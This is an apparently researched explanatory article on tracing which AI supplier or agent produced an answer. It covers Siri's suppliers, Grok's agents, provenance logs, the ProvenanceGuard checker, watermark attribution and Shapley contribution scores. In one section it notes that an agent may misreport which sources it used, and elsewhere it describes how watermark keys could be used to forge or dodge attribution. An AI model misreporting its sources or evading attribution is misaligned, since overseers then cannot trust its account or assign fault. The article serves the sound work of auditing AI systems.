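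The comparison with components is weakest on reliability. A carmaker that tests a sample of brake discs can expect the rest of the batch to behave in much the same way, but a language model that answered a thousand test questions well may still get the next one wrong. Nobody at Apple checks the reply before the user sees it. Apple's support page warns that Siri AI is in beta and that "the quality of outputs may vary". This honest warning weakens the claim that Apple stands behind each answer.

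The supplier's name would help a user judge an answer in one situation, when she checks it against another assistant. Suppose the flat owner doubts Siri's figure and asks Google's Gemini app the same question. If engineers trained Siri's model to imitate a Gemini model, both may have learned the same outdated allowance, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than she would think. ChatGPT would probably be a better check, although it could rely on the same old web page. She can't take this into account unless she knows that Google helped to build Siri.

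The last test is conflicts of interest. The deal with Google is worth roughly $1 billion a year, according to The Next Web. A user who asks Siri which phone to buy, or whether Google has too much power, might want to know about the deal, just as newspaper readers expect to be told when an article is about the paper's owner. These reports contain no allegation that Siri favours Google, so for now the deal is only a reason for disclosure.

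Naming a supplier doesn't remove the conflict either. OpenAI complains that Apple made ChatGPT hard to reach by requiring people to ask for it by name and showing its answers in cramped windows. In June, OpenAI's lawyers were considering a formal claim that Apple had broken the companies' agreement. OpenAI's complaint is self-interested, but Apple has a reason to keep people with Siri. It also has a reason to send them elsewhere. Bloomberg expected Apple to earn money when users subscribe to outside chatbots through the App Store. Users don't learn about the dispute or Apple's incentives from seeing the name "ChatGPT" on the screen.

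The defence therefore justifies Siri's single voice but not the privacy notices. Siri can honestly answer as Siri if Apple tells people once, where they are likely to look, that Google helped to build its models and that some requests run in Google's data centres. Siri should also answer truthfully when asked what it runs on. Apple's technical article gives most of this information, but people who want to know where their questions go are much more likely to open a privacy notice.

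Naming a supplier can also be a way to avoid responsibility for its output. TensorFeed, a site that summarises AI news, describes a reported plan for a notice telling users that Apple is not responsible for what outside models write. Whatever the notice's legal effect, users would see Apple credit the supplier and disclaim responsibility for its output in the same message.

### Grok's four agents

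When Siri names ChatGPT, the user learns that a different company's model is answering under different data rules. She may learn much less from the names of agents inside one company's product. Grok 4.20, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, uses four agents that work as a team, and many press reports gave them personal names.

Cloudflare offers developers access to the model, and its page *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent* explains that several agents work in parallel. The sample replies on the page don't name those agents, and each gives a single answer from one "assistant". In one example, the model was asked why the moon looks larger near the horizon. It produced 2,319 tokens, or pieces of words, of which 2,230 were hidden reasoning and 89 were the answer. A reader of the two-sentence answer can't tell which agent contributed what, or whether the agents disagreed.

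The replies give the developer a good deal of information about sources but none about which agents contributed. For a question about the week's news, the output lists web searches and attaches links to exact positions in the text.

Cloudflare lists Grok 4.20 as one model and does not say whether its agents had different training. If the agents are one model in different roles, like the sub-agents in OpenAI's code review example, a plain label such as "fact check" would be more informative to the user than a personal name. A personal name also suggests a separate mind, which makes agreement among the four agents look like stronger evidence than it is.

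The news question in Cloudflare's example was about xAI. The reply reported Musk's admission in court that xAI had partly used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and it also said a newer Grok model had "strong benchmarks and aggressive pricing". Readers who know that xAI makes Grok can take that praise with some caution, but knowing which of the four agents wrote it would not help them judge it.

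## Recording each agent's part and checking that the answer names the right source

In the Grok example, the developer received links from passages of text to web pages, but not to agents. Truthful credit requires both kinds of link, so the software has to save an identifier for each agent, what each agent received and returned, which later steps used each output, and what evidence supports each claim in the answer.

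Agent identifiers are the easiest part to record. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, labels each sub-agent turn with the sub-agent's type. *What launched this turn?*, a guide to its log files, reports 10,291 of these labels on sub-agents' turns and none on the main agent's. Other labels name the outside tool or the packaged instructions behind a turn. A developer can use these labels to work out how many turns each sub-agent took or how much it cost. But the labels cover whole turns, so they don't show which sub-agent supplied a particular figure in the final reply.

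### A record of the tax answer

Suppose the rules agent returned the government's whole table of allowances, and the lead agent read the wrong row. A log of the run might look like this:

| Agent | Received | Produced |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agent | The user's question, her £60,000 gain and her salary | A request to the rules agent for this year's allowance and the higher rate |
| Rules agent | The lead agent's request | The official table of allowances, with its web address, and the 24% rate |
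| Lead agent | The table and the rate | A sum for the calculator: (£60,000 − £12,300) × 24% |
| Calculator agent | The sum | £11,448 |
| Lead agent | The table, the rate and £11,448 | The reply to the user |

A developer can see from this log that the lead agent had already received the correct £3,000 when it sent £12,300 to the calculator. If the lead agent had asked for the wrong year, the mistake would be in its request. If the rules agent had used an old web page, that page's address would be in its output.

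*From Agent Traces to Trust* calls this kind of record a structured log, a list of events in order. An execution graph adds links between the events, so a developer can trace the £11,448 back to the calculator and from there to the lead agent's message. An evidence graph links each claim to the text that supports or contradicts it. The survey defines nine kinds of link. "Derive", for instance, connects the £11,448 to the £12,300 used to calculate it. "Support" and "contradict" connect two pieces of text based on their content, regardless of the order of events.

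A claim can derive from a source that doesn't support it, as the tax error shows. The £12,300 in the reply derives from the official table, but the table gives £3,000 for this year. An execution graph alone would make the figure look well sourced.

For messages between agents, the survey lists the sender, the receiver, their roles, the content, the delegated task, the cited evidence and whether anyone has verified it. The verification field would have been useful here, because the calculator multiplied a figure that no agent had checked.

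### Where the link breaks

The link to each source is lost when the lead agent merges the allowance, the rate and the calculator's result into one sentence. The log records what the lead agent had received by then, but not which words came from which message or whether the lead agent used the table at all. The £12,300 could have come from its training instead.

Software can record that one agent received another's message, but according to the survey, someone always has to infer whether the message made a difference, however detailed the logs are. To find out, a developer has to alter the rules agent's message, rerun the task, and see whether the reply changes. The survey therefore recommends logging each step rather than each word, and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs and on a procedure for judging whether sources support claims.

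Matching numbers often fails to identify the right source. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) studies papers written by AI research agents, whose logs contain thousands of results, many with the same value for different quantities. The main difficulty is working out which result a sentence refers to. The tax table has the same problem on a small scale, because the correct figure, £3,000, would have matched the entries for more than one year.

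Developers can instead make the agent write the link in a form that a program can check. *TRACER* (2026) requires every sentence to carry the identifier of a tool's output, an exact passage from that output, and a relation such as quotation, compression or inference. The passage must match the output character by character, so an invented quotation fails. But "£12,300" would pass, because it is in the official table. *TRACER* also requires the passage to contain enough information to support the sentence, but comparing characters can't test that.

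Every agent that handles the claim also has to preserve the link. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) scores each agent in a chain on whether it passes on the source, the evidence, the support status and the claim's history unchanged. Each score covers only one stage. If three successive agents each kept 90% of the links intact, and their failures were independent, only about 73% of the links would reach the user. The checks also treat the labels an agent receives as correct, so agents that pass on a wrong source unchanged still get full scores.

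Even a complete set of links can mislead if the sources copy one another. In an example from *LaunderBench* (2026), every web page an agent finds dates the founding of a place called Veramoor to 1204, but the citations all lead back to one anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. If the rules agent had found £12,300 on five websites, the record would need links between those websites to show whether the figure came from five independent sources or just one.

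### When the fact is right but the source is wrong

*ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical assistant that writes "According to the patient's chart, empagliflozin reduced a mortality endpoint." Empagliflozin is a diabetes drug, and the finding comes from a clinical trial, not the chart. A doctor who believed the sentence might think this patient was already taking the drug and doing well on it. Most fact-checking programs would pass the sentence because they pool all the sources and accept support from any of them.

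The same thing could happen with the tax answer if the lead agent gave the correct allowance but attributed it to an uploaded letter from the user's accountant. The user would think a professional had already looked at her case, and might not ask one. Misattribution also makes errors harder to fix, because a developer looking for every answer that relied on an outdated web page will miss the ones that name a different source.

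Alvarez and colleagues, who work at the Spanish company Multiverse Computing, built a program to catch this error. ProvenanceGuard runs after an assistant has drafted its answer, and works as follows:

1. It reads the saved trace and keeps the output of each tool separate, with the tool's name and a source identifier.
2. It splits the answer into claims that each state one fact, and preserves numbers, dates and any source the answer names.
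3. It looks for the likeliest source of each claim. To do this it converts the claim and every chunk of source text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It averages the chunks of each source and picks the source whose average is most similar to the claim.
4. A language model judges whether that source supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Separate checks test whether the claim's numbers and names occur in the source.
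5. A statistical classifier combines these signals into a probability that the source supports the claim. Anything below 0.65 fails.
6. It compares the source it found with the one the answer names or implies. If the two are of incompatible kinds, the claim fails even though the fact is right.

If even one claim fails the check, the program blocks the whole answer, rewrites or removes the faulty parts, and checks the answer again. In one invented example, an answer said that a patient named Felipe Costa had asthma "According to PubMed evidence" (PubMed is a database of medical research). The program traced the claim to the patient's history, found that the history supported it, and changed the attribution.

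### How well ProvenanceGuard works

In the main test, ProvenanceGuard blocked 138 of the 139 claims it should have blocked. All 139 were unsupported claims. Supported facts credited to the wrong source did not occur naturally in the test data, so the result is little evidence of how well the program catches misattribution. ProvenanceGuard also blocked 67 of the 222 claims that were fine, or about 30%. MiniCheck, an existing checker that pools its sources, caught about 135 of the 139, and the difference between the two programs' overall scores could easily be due to chance.

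Alvarez and colleagues directly tested whether the program could catch misattributions by planting 50 errors, in which an answer credited a fact from a patient's record to the medical literature or the other way round. The program caught all 50, but the test was easy because each case contained one obvious swap between two very different kinds of source.

Picking the exact source is much harder. The program did so for 85.8% of claims in the main test, where each claim had at most two candidates. In a harder test with many similar sources, it picked the right one for only 50.3% of claims, and got both the source and its relation to the claim right for only 22.9%. The worst results came when the wrong candidates included charts on the same topic or for a different patient. The program could still block bad answers in the harder test, since a cautious program can reject a claim without knowing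 where it came from. But a credit line has to name a source, and under these conditions the program would name the wrong one about half the time. Other models the team trained for the task picked the right source in up to 71% of cases, although that comparison counted claims differently.

The program blocked 173 of 281 full answers and resolved all 173, but this overstates how well the repairs worked. In 144 cases, it replaced what it could not verify with a cautious non-answer. The same program also judged each repair.

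ProvenanceGuard would probably have accepted the flat owner's £12,300, because the figure is in the official table and the reply gives no tax year to check. If the rules agent had used an old web page instead, that page would fully support the figure, and the program doesn't check whether a source is correct. The program would have been more likely to catch a reply that mentioned the "2026 to 2027 allowance", because an old page would not contain those dates.

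### Whether responsibility depends on such a record

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* uses an example to show why responsibility needs a causal record. An agent combines several skills that have each passed their own safety review, but together the skills break regulations, and no single developer designed the combination. The paper concludes that a responsible system must measure what each party contributed, support that measurement with verified records of the run, and produce the records early enough for someone to step in.

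The paper also offers a formal definition of responsibility. It starts from a party's causal contribution to a harm:

contribution = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, if the party's decisions had been neutralised)

A contribution counts only if a reasonably informed actor in the party's role would have foreseen the harm, so a company can't avoid responsibility by keeping poor documentation. Each party's share of responsibility is proportional to its contribution. These shares and a remainder add up to 1. The remainder is assigned to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or certification.

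In a hypothetical version of the tax case, suppose a developer replays the run many times and the wrong allowance reaches the user in 90% of the replays. Replacing the lead agent's reading of the table with a careful one lowers the error rate to 10%, so the lead agent's maker contributed 0.8. If the rules agent instead marks the current year clearly, the rate falls from 90% to 50%, so that agent's maker contributed 0.4. Replacing the calculator doesn't change the rate, so the calculator contributed 0. If both makers could have foreseen the error, the lead agent's maker bears twice as much responsibility as the rules agent's.

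The definition gives this ratio but not the actual shares. Under the formula, the two makers could bear two-thirds and one-third, or 40% and 20% with the other 40% left to institutions. The definition also fails when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the wrong answer. Suppose the rules agent returned £12,300 from an old page, and the lead agent would have recalled the same figure from its training anyway. Correcting either one alone would not have helped the user, so the formula sets both contributions to zero.

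The paper acknowledges that contribution is a "theoretical anchor" that nobody observes directly, and suggests approximating it from traces and replays. Its experiments test the narrower question of whether a trace can give early warning of failure. On four sets of agent tasks, monitoring programs that saw only the first part of a run predicted failure much better than chance. These results don't show how much the risk would have changed without a particular party.

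The paper also accepts that people can always identify the responsible parties from a list of who built or runs each component, even without full provenance. This weakens the claim in its title, at least outside disputes among suppliers.

The paper's answer to the objection about cost is weaker still. Critics say detailed records favour large companies that can afford them. The paper replies that lack of trust limits the use of agents more than cost does, and cites research on public trust in driverless cars. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but small developers would still have to pay for the records.

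### Why an agent's own account is not enough

Asking the assistant which agents it used would take much less work than recording each agent's part, but it would give weaker evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* treats a model's own report of what it used as the weakest kind of link, because a model can cite a passage it never used, or act on a stored memory without mentioning it. The reasoning a model writes out is also part of its output, and may not match how it reached the answer. If the flat owner asked where the £12,300 came from, the assistant might name the government's website simply because that is a likely source for a tax allowance.

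Neely (2026) argues in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* that an agent's explanation is of very little use in a dispute, where people want to know who authorised an action, within what limits, and what happened. Neely thinks a chat log is enough for an agent that books meetings, but that an agent that spends money, makes commitments for a business or advises a customer needs a proper record. The tax assistant needs one too by that test.

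A trace is better evidence than an explanation, but the company that runs the assistant usually also keeps the trace. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that such a record is only as trustworthy as whoever kept it. The survey found that the descriptions of the tracing systems it compared didn't mention signed traces or other protection against later changes. A company could delete the entry in which its lead agent misread the table, and the user's lawyer would have no way to tell. Tamper-proofing would fix that, but a tamper-proof trace can still contain a wrong link between a claim and its source.

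There is also no agreed way yet to measure how complete a trace is or how accurate its links are. The survey covers 71 works, and none of the benchmarks it catalogues tests the whole chain from evidence through tools and memory to the final answer. These works were found by following citations from 15 starting points, so some may have been missed.

### What a full record exposes

A full record of the tax answer would contain the user's salary, the size of her gain and the fact that she rents out a flat, and would repeat these details wherever the lead agent passed them on. Other traces contain passwords, confidential documents, or things the assistant remembers from earlier conversations. The survey recommends collecting less, limiting access, encrypting the records and setting dates for deleting them. But removing private material can also remove what an auditor would need to check. The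 survey raises the option of sealing only the structure of the trace, meaning which steps took place and in what order, so that an auditor could detect a deletion without reading the messages.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* proposes a approach that would require far more data. The aim is to detect assistants that gradually narrow people's choices, which would mean following many users over weeks or months. The paper answers objections about cost and conflicting values, but does not discuss the objection that following users this way would be surveillance.

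The tax example suggests that a company could keep its links to public sources for years and delete the messages between agents, which contain the private details, after a few weeks. The link that would help the flat owner most runs from the £12,300 to the table's row for 2022 to 2023, and it reveals nothing about her because the table is public. But developers could not replay the run once the messages were deleted, and she might not discover the mistake until she pays the tax months later. Anyone investigating which agent went wrong might then have little to work with except the text of the answer.

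## Recovering who wrote what from the answer text alone

Copying an answer also separates it from its log. If the flat owner pastes the sentence about her £11,448 into an email to her accountant, the accountant gets only the sentence, without the log.

Implicit Execution Tracing, a method from *When Only the Final Text Survives*, could help show which agent wrote what. It gives each agent a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor who holds the keys then measures whose key best fits each part of the text. Researchers call this kind of hidden signal a watermark. Most watermarks show only whether AI wrote a text, which is also what the European Union asks for in its new code of practice, according to Munch (2026) in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

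### How a key changes the wording

A language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time. It first scores every token in its vocabulary, and higher-scoring tokens are more likely to come next. Often several tokens would fit. The reply could tell the flat owner that she "would owe" the tax, "will owe" it or "would have to pay" it. A watermark uses this freedom.

A simple watermark uses the key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary into two random halves, then slightly raises the scores of one half. In ordinary text, about 50 of every 100 tokens would fall in the favoured half. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text in which 65 of 100 do. The probability of getting at least 65 by chance is below 0.2%, so this is good evidence that the writer used the key.

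Implicit Execution Tracing replaces the two halves with a more gradual scheme. At each position, the agent's key and the preceding token determine a new order for the whole vocabulary. The software raises the scores at some places in that order and lowers them at others, and the model then chooses its token as usual. In the experiments, the order depended on only one preceding token, so changing a word should damage the signal only at that word and the next. In its documentation for *SynthID*, the watermark in Gemini's text, Google suggests a span of five tokens and explains that longer spans make the signal easier to detect but also easier to damage by editing.

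### Finding where one agent's passage ends

The auditor first gives every token a score x for every agent, which is high when the token fits that agent's key. One token is weak evidence, so the auditor averages the scores over a window of w tokens that slides along the text:

f(t, a) = [x(t, a) + x(t+1, a) + … + x(t+w−1, a)] ÷ w

Here a is the agent and t is the first token in the window. The experiments used windows of 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words, and moved them 16 tokens at a time. For each window, the auditor works out the margin between the two agents that fit best:

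z(t) = highest f(t, a) − second-highest f(t, a)

Then comes a running total of how far the margins lie above or below their average:

C(t) = sum of (z − average z), from the start of the stretch up to t

The most likely boundary is where the absolute value of C is largest. If that value exceeds a set threshold, the auditor marks a boundary and continues with the rest of the text. The auditor attributes each stretch between boundaries to the agent whose key fits it best.

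Suppose the tax assistant had joined two paragraphs without rewriting them, one by the rules agent about the allowance and one by the lead agent about what to do next. With a threshold of 0.3, the invented scores for six windows might be:

| Window | f, rules agent | f, lead agent | Margin z | z − average (0.4) | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.4 |
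| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

C peaks at 0.5 in the third window, so the auditor puts the boundary there. It credits the rules agent with the text before the boundary and the lead agent with the text after it.

This rule depends on the size of the margin, not on which agent is ahead, so it can miss boundaries. If the lead agent's key had fitted its paragraph just as strongly, with margins of 0.6 in the last two windows, C would have stayed within 0.2 of zero. The auditor would have missed the boundary, even though the best-fitting agent changes halfway through. A lower threshold would catch it but might create false boundaries elsewhere. The experiments also used smoothing and a local search for boundaries, which may make such misses rarer.

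### Results with four to six agents

The main experiment used groups of four, five and six agents in three arrangements. In a star, one central agent exchanges messages with all the others. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a tree, the work branches. Every agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B, the small model behind the office assistant that Rapp and colleagues tested. Each combination had 100 samples. The auditor received the agents' messages joined into one text and had to recover who wrote what.

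Token accuracy is the share of tokens credited to the right agent. Overlap compares the predicted passages with the true ones, and a perfect match scores 1. These are the ranges across all nine combinations:

| Method | Token accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit Execution Tracing | 94–96% | 0.93–0.94 |
| Splitting at simple textual separators | 45–71% | 0.31–0.56 |
| Random boundaries | 45–58% | 0.31–0.42 |
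| Asking DeepSeek | 20–30% | 0.11–0.18 |
| Asking ChatGPT | 18–29% | 0.10–0.17 |

The arrangement of the agents made almost no difference, and adding agents lowered accuracy only slightly. Only the first method had a planted signal to find, so the gap between the methods is less informative than it looks. ChatGPT and DeepSeek also had a harder task than the splitting methods because they had to work out which passages shared a writer, and they did little better than guessing. The splitting methods did not have to do this, because the scoring matched their passages to agents in order.

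Signal strength affected accuracy more than the number of agents did. In a chain, reducing the signal to 40% of its strength in the main experiment cut accuracy from 95% to 86% with four agents, and from 94% to 83% with six.

The method also scored 100% on recovering the structure of the conversations, because the software keeps a running record of which agents have passed information to which, turns that record into a number, and also hides the number in the wording. The score counts how many turns the auditor credited to the right agent. If the auditor credited every turn correctly but about 5% of tokens to the wrong agent, the errors were probably at the edges of turns, where a 64-token window mixes two agents' words.

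Keys might be unnecessary if agents wrote in recognisably different styles. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier that could tell which of five companies' chat models had written an answer 97.1% of the time. But when the same model wrote every answer and only the method of picking each token varied, the classifier could tell two methods apart at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Specialists that share a model also have different instructions, which may make them a little easier to tell apart. Training one model on another's text also blurs the differences. After two models were trained on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the accuracy of telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. A classifier might therefore struggle to tell Siri's models from the Gemini models behind them.

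### Missing names and scrambled boundaries

Another test looked at whether the keys help to find the agent that caused a failure. It used Who&When, a collection of failed agent runs, and damaged the records in two ways. One version replaced every agent's name with the same generic label. The other kept the turns in order but moved text across the boundaries between them. A language model then tried to pick out the agent at fault, using three different search methods:

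| Record | Right agent found, without keys | Right agent found, with keys |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 35–54% | 29–41% |
| Names removed | 0–5% | 22–26% |
| Boundaries corrupted | 25–36% | 27–39% |

The keys clearly help when the agents' names are gone. Scores are near zero without the keys, but that is almost inevitable, since a model can hardly name the right agent when every agent has the same name. With corrupted boundaries, the keys helped two of the search methods and hurt the third. On undamaged records, all three methods did worse with the keys, so a developer who still has the log should use it instead.

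When the researchers replaced people's names, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders, accuracy barely changed, apart from small drops in the six-agent trees and stars. A company could therefore send an auditor a redacted answer.

### What the signal costs, and where it is weak

The paper reports that the keys preserve the quality of the text, but its main results measure only attribution. Fernandez and colleagues measured the trade-off between quality and detection for ordinary single-key watermarks. They had models rewrite short Python programs with a watermark and then ran the programs. With Llama 3.1 8B at a moderate level of randomness, 92% of the programs still worked, but the detector found the watermark in only 3% of the working ones. With more randomness, it found the watermark in 29%, but only 71% of the programs worked.

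A model has little freedom in how it writes code, because most changes would break the code. Tax answers have the same problem, since a figure such as £12,300 can't be reworded. Google warns that its watermark is less effective on factual answers for this reason, and Google DeepMind (2024) says it works best on long, varied text such as essays.

Watermarks are harder to detect in text from better models. These models tend to put more of the probability on a single next token, so the watermark's small push changes the chosen token less often. When Fernandez and colleagues used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters for the code test, the detector found the watermark in practically none of the working programs. The high scores for Implicit Execution Tracing come from a model about a ninth that size and may not carry over to the stronger models in commercial assistants.

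Shorter passages are also harder to attribute, and the paper gives no results by passage length. The flat owner's sentence has perhaps 30 tokens, less than half a window. With the simple watermark, if 13 of 20 tokens are in the favoured half, the share is the same 65% as before, but chance would produce a share at least that high about 13% of the time.

*Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025) notes that locating watermarked passages is harder than detecting whether a text contains any, and that few researchers have worked on it. In an example from *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2025), an algorithm closely estimated the positions of all four boundaries between passages in a 500-token text, but each passage was 100 tokens long.

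### Who holds the keys

Implicit Execution Tracing assumes that every agent uses its key honestly and that everyone trusts the auditor. Both assumptions are reasonable inside one company, where the same engineers run all the agents and want to find faults. They are much less safe in a dispute between suppliers, where the earlier argument for detailed records was strongest.

A supplier that wanted to avoid blame could leave out the signal. The auditor would still credit its passage to somebody, because the rule always picks the best-fitting key and has no option for "none of these". The same would happen to sentences that the flat owner added to the email herself. Sun and colleagues' classifier was also forced to choose, and when they removed Grok from its list of possible writers, it attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Google's detector avoids this by allowing "uncertain" as a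 result, and an auditor of agents could do the same by requiring a minimum score.

An auditor can, with little loss of accuracy, test keys for agents that may not have contributed. With the weaker signal, accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points when the auditor tested 12 keys although only four agents had taken part.

Anyone who knows an agent's watermark key can also write text that appears to come from that agent. Google advises developers to keep their watermark settings private so that others can't copy the watermark. In a dispute, the auditor would hold every supplier's key and could forge evidence against any of them. If the company that runs the assistant is also the auditor, its evidence is no more trustworthy than a log it could have edited.

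Many developers also can't use the method at present. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, Google staff confirmed that text from its hosted Gemini models is watermarked, after first telling a developer it wasn't. But outsiders have no tool to check such text, and only developers who run a model themselves can manage their own keys, so someone who builds three specialists on hosted Gemini can't give each one a separate key.

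### Wording a passage and supplying its content

Even a perfect auditor would learn only which agent worded a passage. In most assistants that is the lead agent, whoever supplied the facts.

The paper tests some kinds of rewriting, all on a chain of four agents. Translating the text into French and back reduced the overlap score by 4.4%, and going through Chinese reduced it by 5.6%. Regenerating a tenth of the text reduced it by 3.6%, although in that test the auditor was given the true boundaries. These small losses don't necessarily contradict Google's warning that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly weaken its watermark signal. The translations kept the passages in order and much of the wording intact, and choosing among four keys is easier than establishing that a text has a watermark at all.

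A lead agent changes far more than that. It takes one row from a table and writes a new sentence around it, often with its own key. The paper doesn't test this, because its texts are the agents' own messages joined end to end.

Fernandez and colleagues add watermarks to existing text by having a model rewrite it, so their work shows what would probably happen if one agent rewrote another's text. In one example, a small Llama model rewrote a scene from Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* in which Scrooge tells a ghost that it may be the result of indigestion. The new version matched the model's key so closely that a match this strong would occur by chance less than twice in 100,000 tries. The key therefore identifies Llama as the writer, although Dickens invented Scrooge, the ghost and the indigestion. An auditor couldn't learn that from the key, or that Llama left out Dickens's "crumb of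 cheese" and turned a pun on gravy and grave into a remark about gristle and flesh.

In the tax example, the lead agent wrote the whole reply, so its key would match every sentence. If the lead agent had misread the table, the auditor would name the right agent, but only by luck. If the rules agent had taken £12,300 from an old web page, the auditor would still name the lead agent, and the wrong developer would get the complaint. The auditor would not name the calculator in either case.

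A source can leave some trace in text that another model writes from it. Fernandez and colleagues cite studies that detected watermarked documents after a model had been trained on them or had retrieved them to answer questions. Writing style can also survive rewriting. Sun and colleagues' classifiers still identified the original writer 91.4% of the time after another model had paraphrased the answers, and 58.1% of the time after it had summarised them, compared with 20% for guessing. But these classifiers used whole answers, and a single number in a new sentence has hardly any style to preserve.

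Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Your Agent?*, avoid the problem by marking an earlier stage, the short explanations an agent writes before it uses a tool. The mark doesn't change which tool the agent chooses. The agent can write each explanation in one of two subtly different styles, and the order of the styles in two consecutive explanations encodes a 0 or a 1. Because the auditor compares the two explanations, a change in the agent's memory that affects both alike should cancel out. The method recovered 98.5% of these digits while the agents' memories and skills kept changing, and 95.2% after deliberate attacks. A lead agent could rewrite the entire final answer without affecting the signal. But the explanations are in the log, which the flat owner's accountant doesn't have.

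Implicit Execution Tracing suits answers that keep the specialists' own words, such as a long report with a section by each specialist, or a chat after a handoff. In the tax reply, a tax year written beside the allowance would survive copying just as well, and the accountant could read it without a key.

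## Measuring how much each agent contributed

A watermark can show at best which agent worded a sentence. To measure how much an agent contributed, researchers usually remove or alter that agent, run the same tasks again and use the change in results as its contribution score.

### Three scores for the rules agent

The mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group can share out what its members achieve together. A coalition is any subset of the agents, from none of them to the whole team. Its value, written v, is how well the assistant performs when only those agents take part. For the tax assistant, v could be the share of capital gains questions that it answers correctly. Suppose a developer tests every coalition on a large set of questions and gets these results:

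| Coalition | Value |
|---|---|
| Lead agent alone | 0.2 |
| Lead agent and calculator | 0.3 |
| Lead agent and rules agent | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.9 |
| Any coalition without the lead agent | 0 |

The simplest score, called leave-one-out, compares the full team with the team that lacks one agent:

leave-one-out score of agent i = v(all agents) − v(all agents except i)

The rules agent scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, the calculator 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the lead agent 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. Each score is how much the team's performance would drop if that agent stopped working. The scores are not shares of the result, since they add up to 1.9, more than twice what the team achieves. The total is this high because a question that needs all three agents counts towards all three scores.

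The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, does divide up the total. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time, and credit each with the improvement at the moment it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order:

| Order of joining | Lead agent adds | Rules agent adds | Calculator adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead, rules, calculator | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
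| Lead, calculator, rules | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Rules, lead, calculator | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Rules, calculator, lead | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Calculator, lead, rules | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Calculator, rules, lead | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

For n agents, the same calculation in one line is:

φ(i) = sum over every coalition S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

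Here |S| is the number of agents in S, and the fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly those agents join before i. The three values add up to 0.9. Interchangeable agents get equal shares, and an agent that never makes a difference gets nothing.

In half of the orders, the rules agent joins before the lead agent and adds nothing, because no agent is there to write a reply. No developer would run a team without a lead agent, so the developer can treat the lead agent as fixed. The starting point is then 0.2, the lead agent's score alone, and the specialists share the 0.7 they add. The rules agent adds 0.3 if it joins before the calculator and 0.6 if it joins after, so it gets the average, 0.45. The calculator gets the remaining 0.25.

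The developer therefore has three figures for the rules agent's contribution, 0.6, 0.25 and 0.45, all calculated from the same test results. The 0.6 is how much the team loses without the agent. The 0.25 is the agent's share of everything the team achieves, counting the lead agent as one of three contributors. The 0.45 is its share of what the specialists add, assuming the lead agent is always present. None of the three is the true figure, so a score means little unless whoever reports it says how it was calculated.

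### Removing an agent or replacing its model

The scores also depend on how the developer changes an agent. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of changing one. They built teams of four or five specialists, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for four benchmarks. PlanCraft uses crafting puzzles from the game Minecraft, and WorkBench uses office tasks such as scheduling meetings and sending emails. BrowseComp-Plus uses hard research questions about a fixed library of about 100,000 documents, and LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests.

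Lu and colleagues arranged each team in four ways. Two had no lead agent, and the specialists either worked separately or shared their findings as equals. In the other two, a lead agent divided up the work and wrote the answer, and the specialists either reported only to it or also talked to one another. The researchers calculated the scores on 100 tasks per benchmark, then used 200 other tasks to test whether acting on the scores improved the team.

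| Change to the agent | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Removal | How much the team needs somebody in that job |
| Imagined removal | A language model's estimate of the same thing, without running the smaller team |
| Model replacement | How much the agent's present model matters, compared with one particular substitute |
| Prompt improvement | How much the team gains if the agent gets better instructions |

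When credit was measured by removing agents, most of it went to those the team could not work without. In every team with a lead agent, removing that agent did the most damage, with Shapley values between 0.16 and 0.34. (The paper prints these as negative numbers because it reports the change after removal.) In the two programming teams without a lead agent, the coder scored 0.62 and 0.64. Lu and colleagues let only the coder edit the program, so its high scores partly reflect how they assigned the tools.

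The lead agent appeared far less important when it stayed in place but its model was changed to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with Shapley values between −0.04 and +0.03. The team needed a lead agent, but it hardly mattered which of these two models the agent used. The coder's model did matter, but a better prompt for the coder added only 0.02 to 0.03, so an agent can be vital to a team and still offer little room for improvement.

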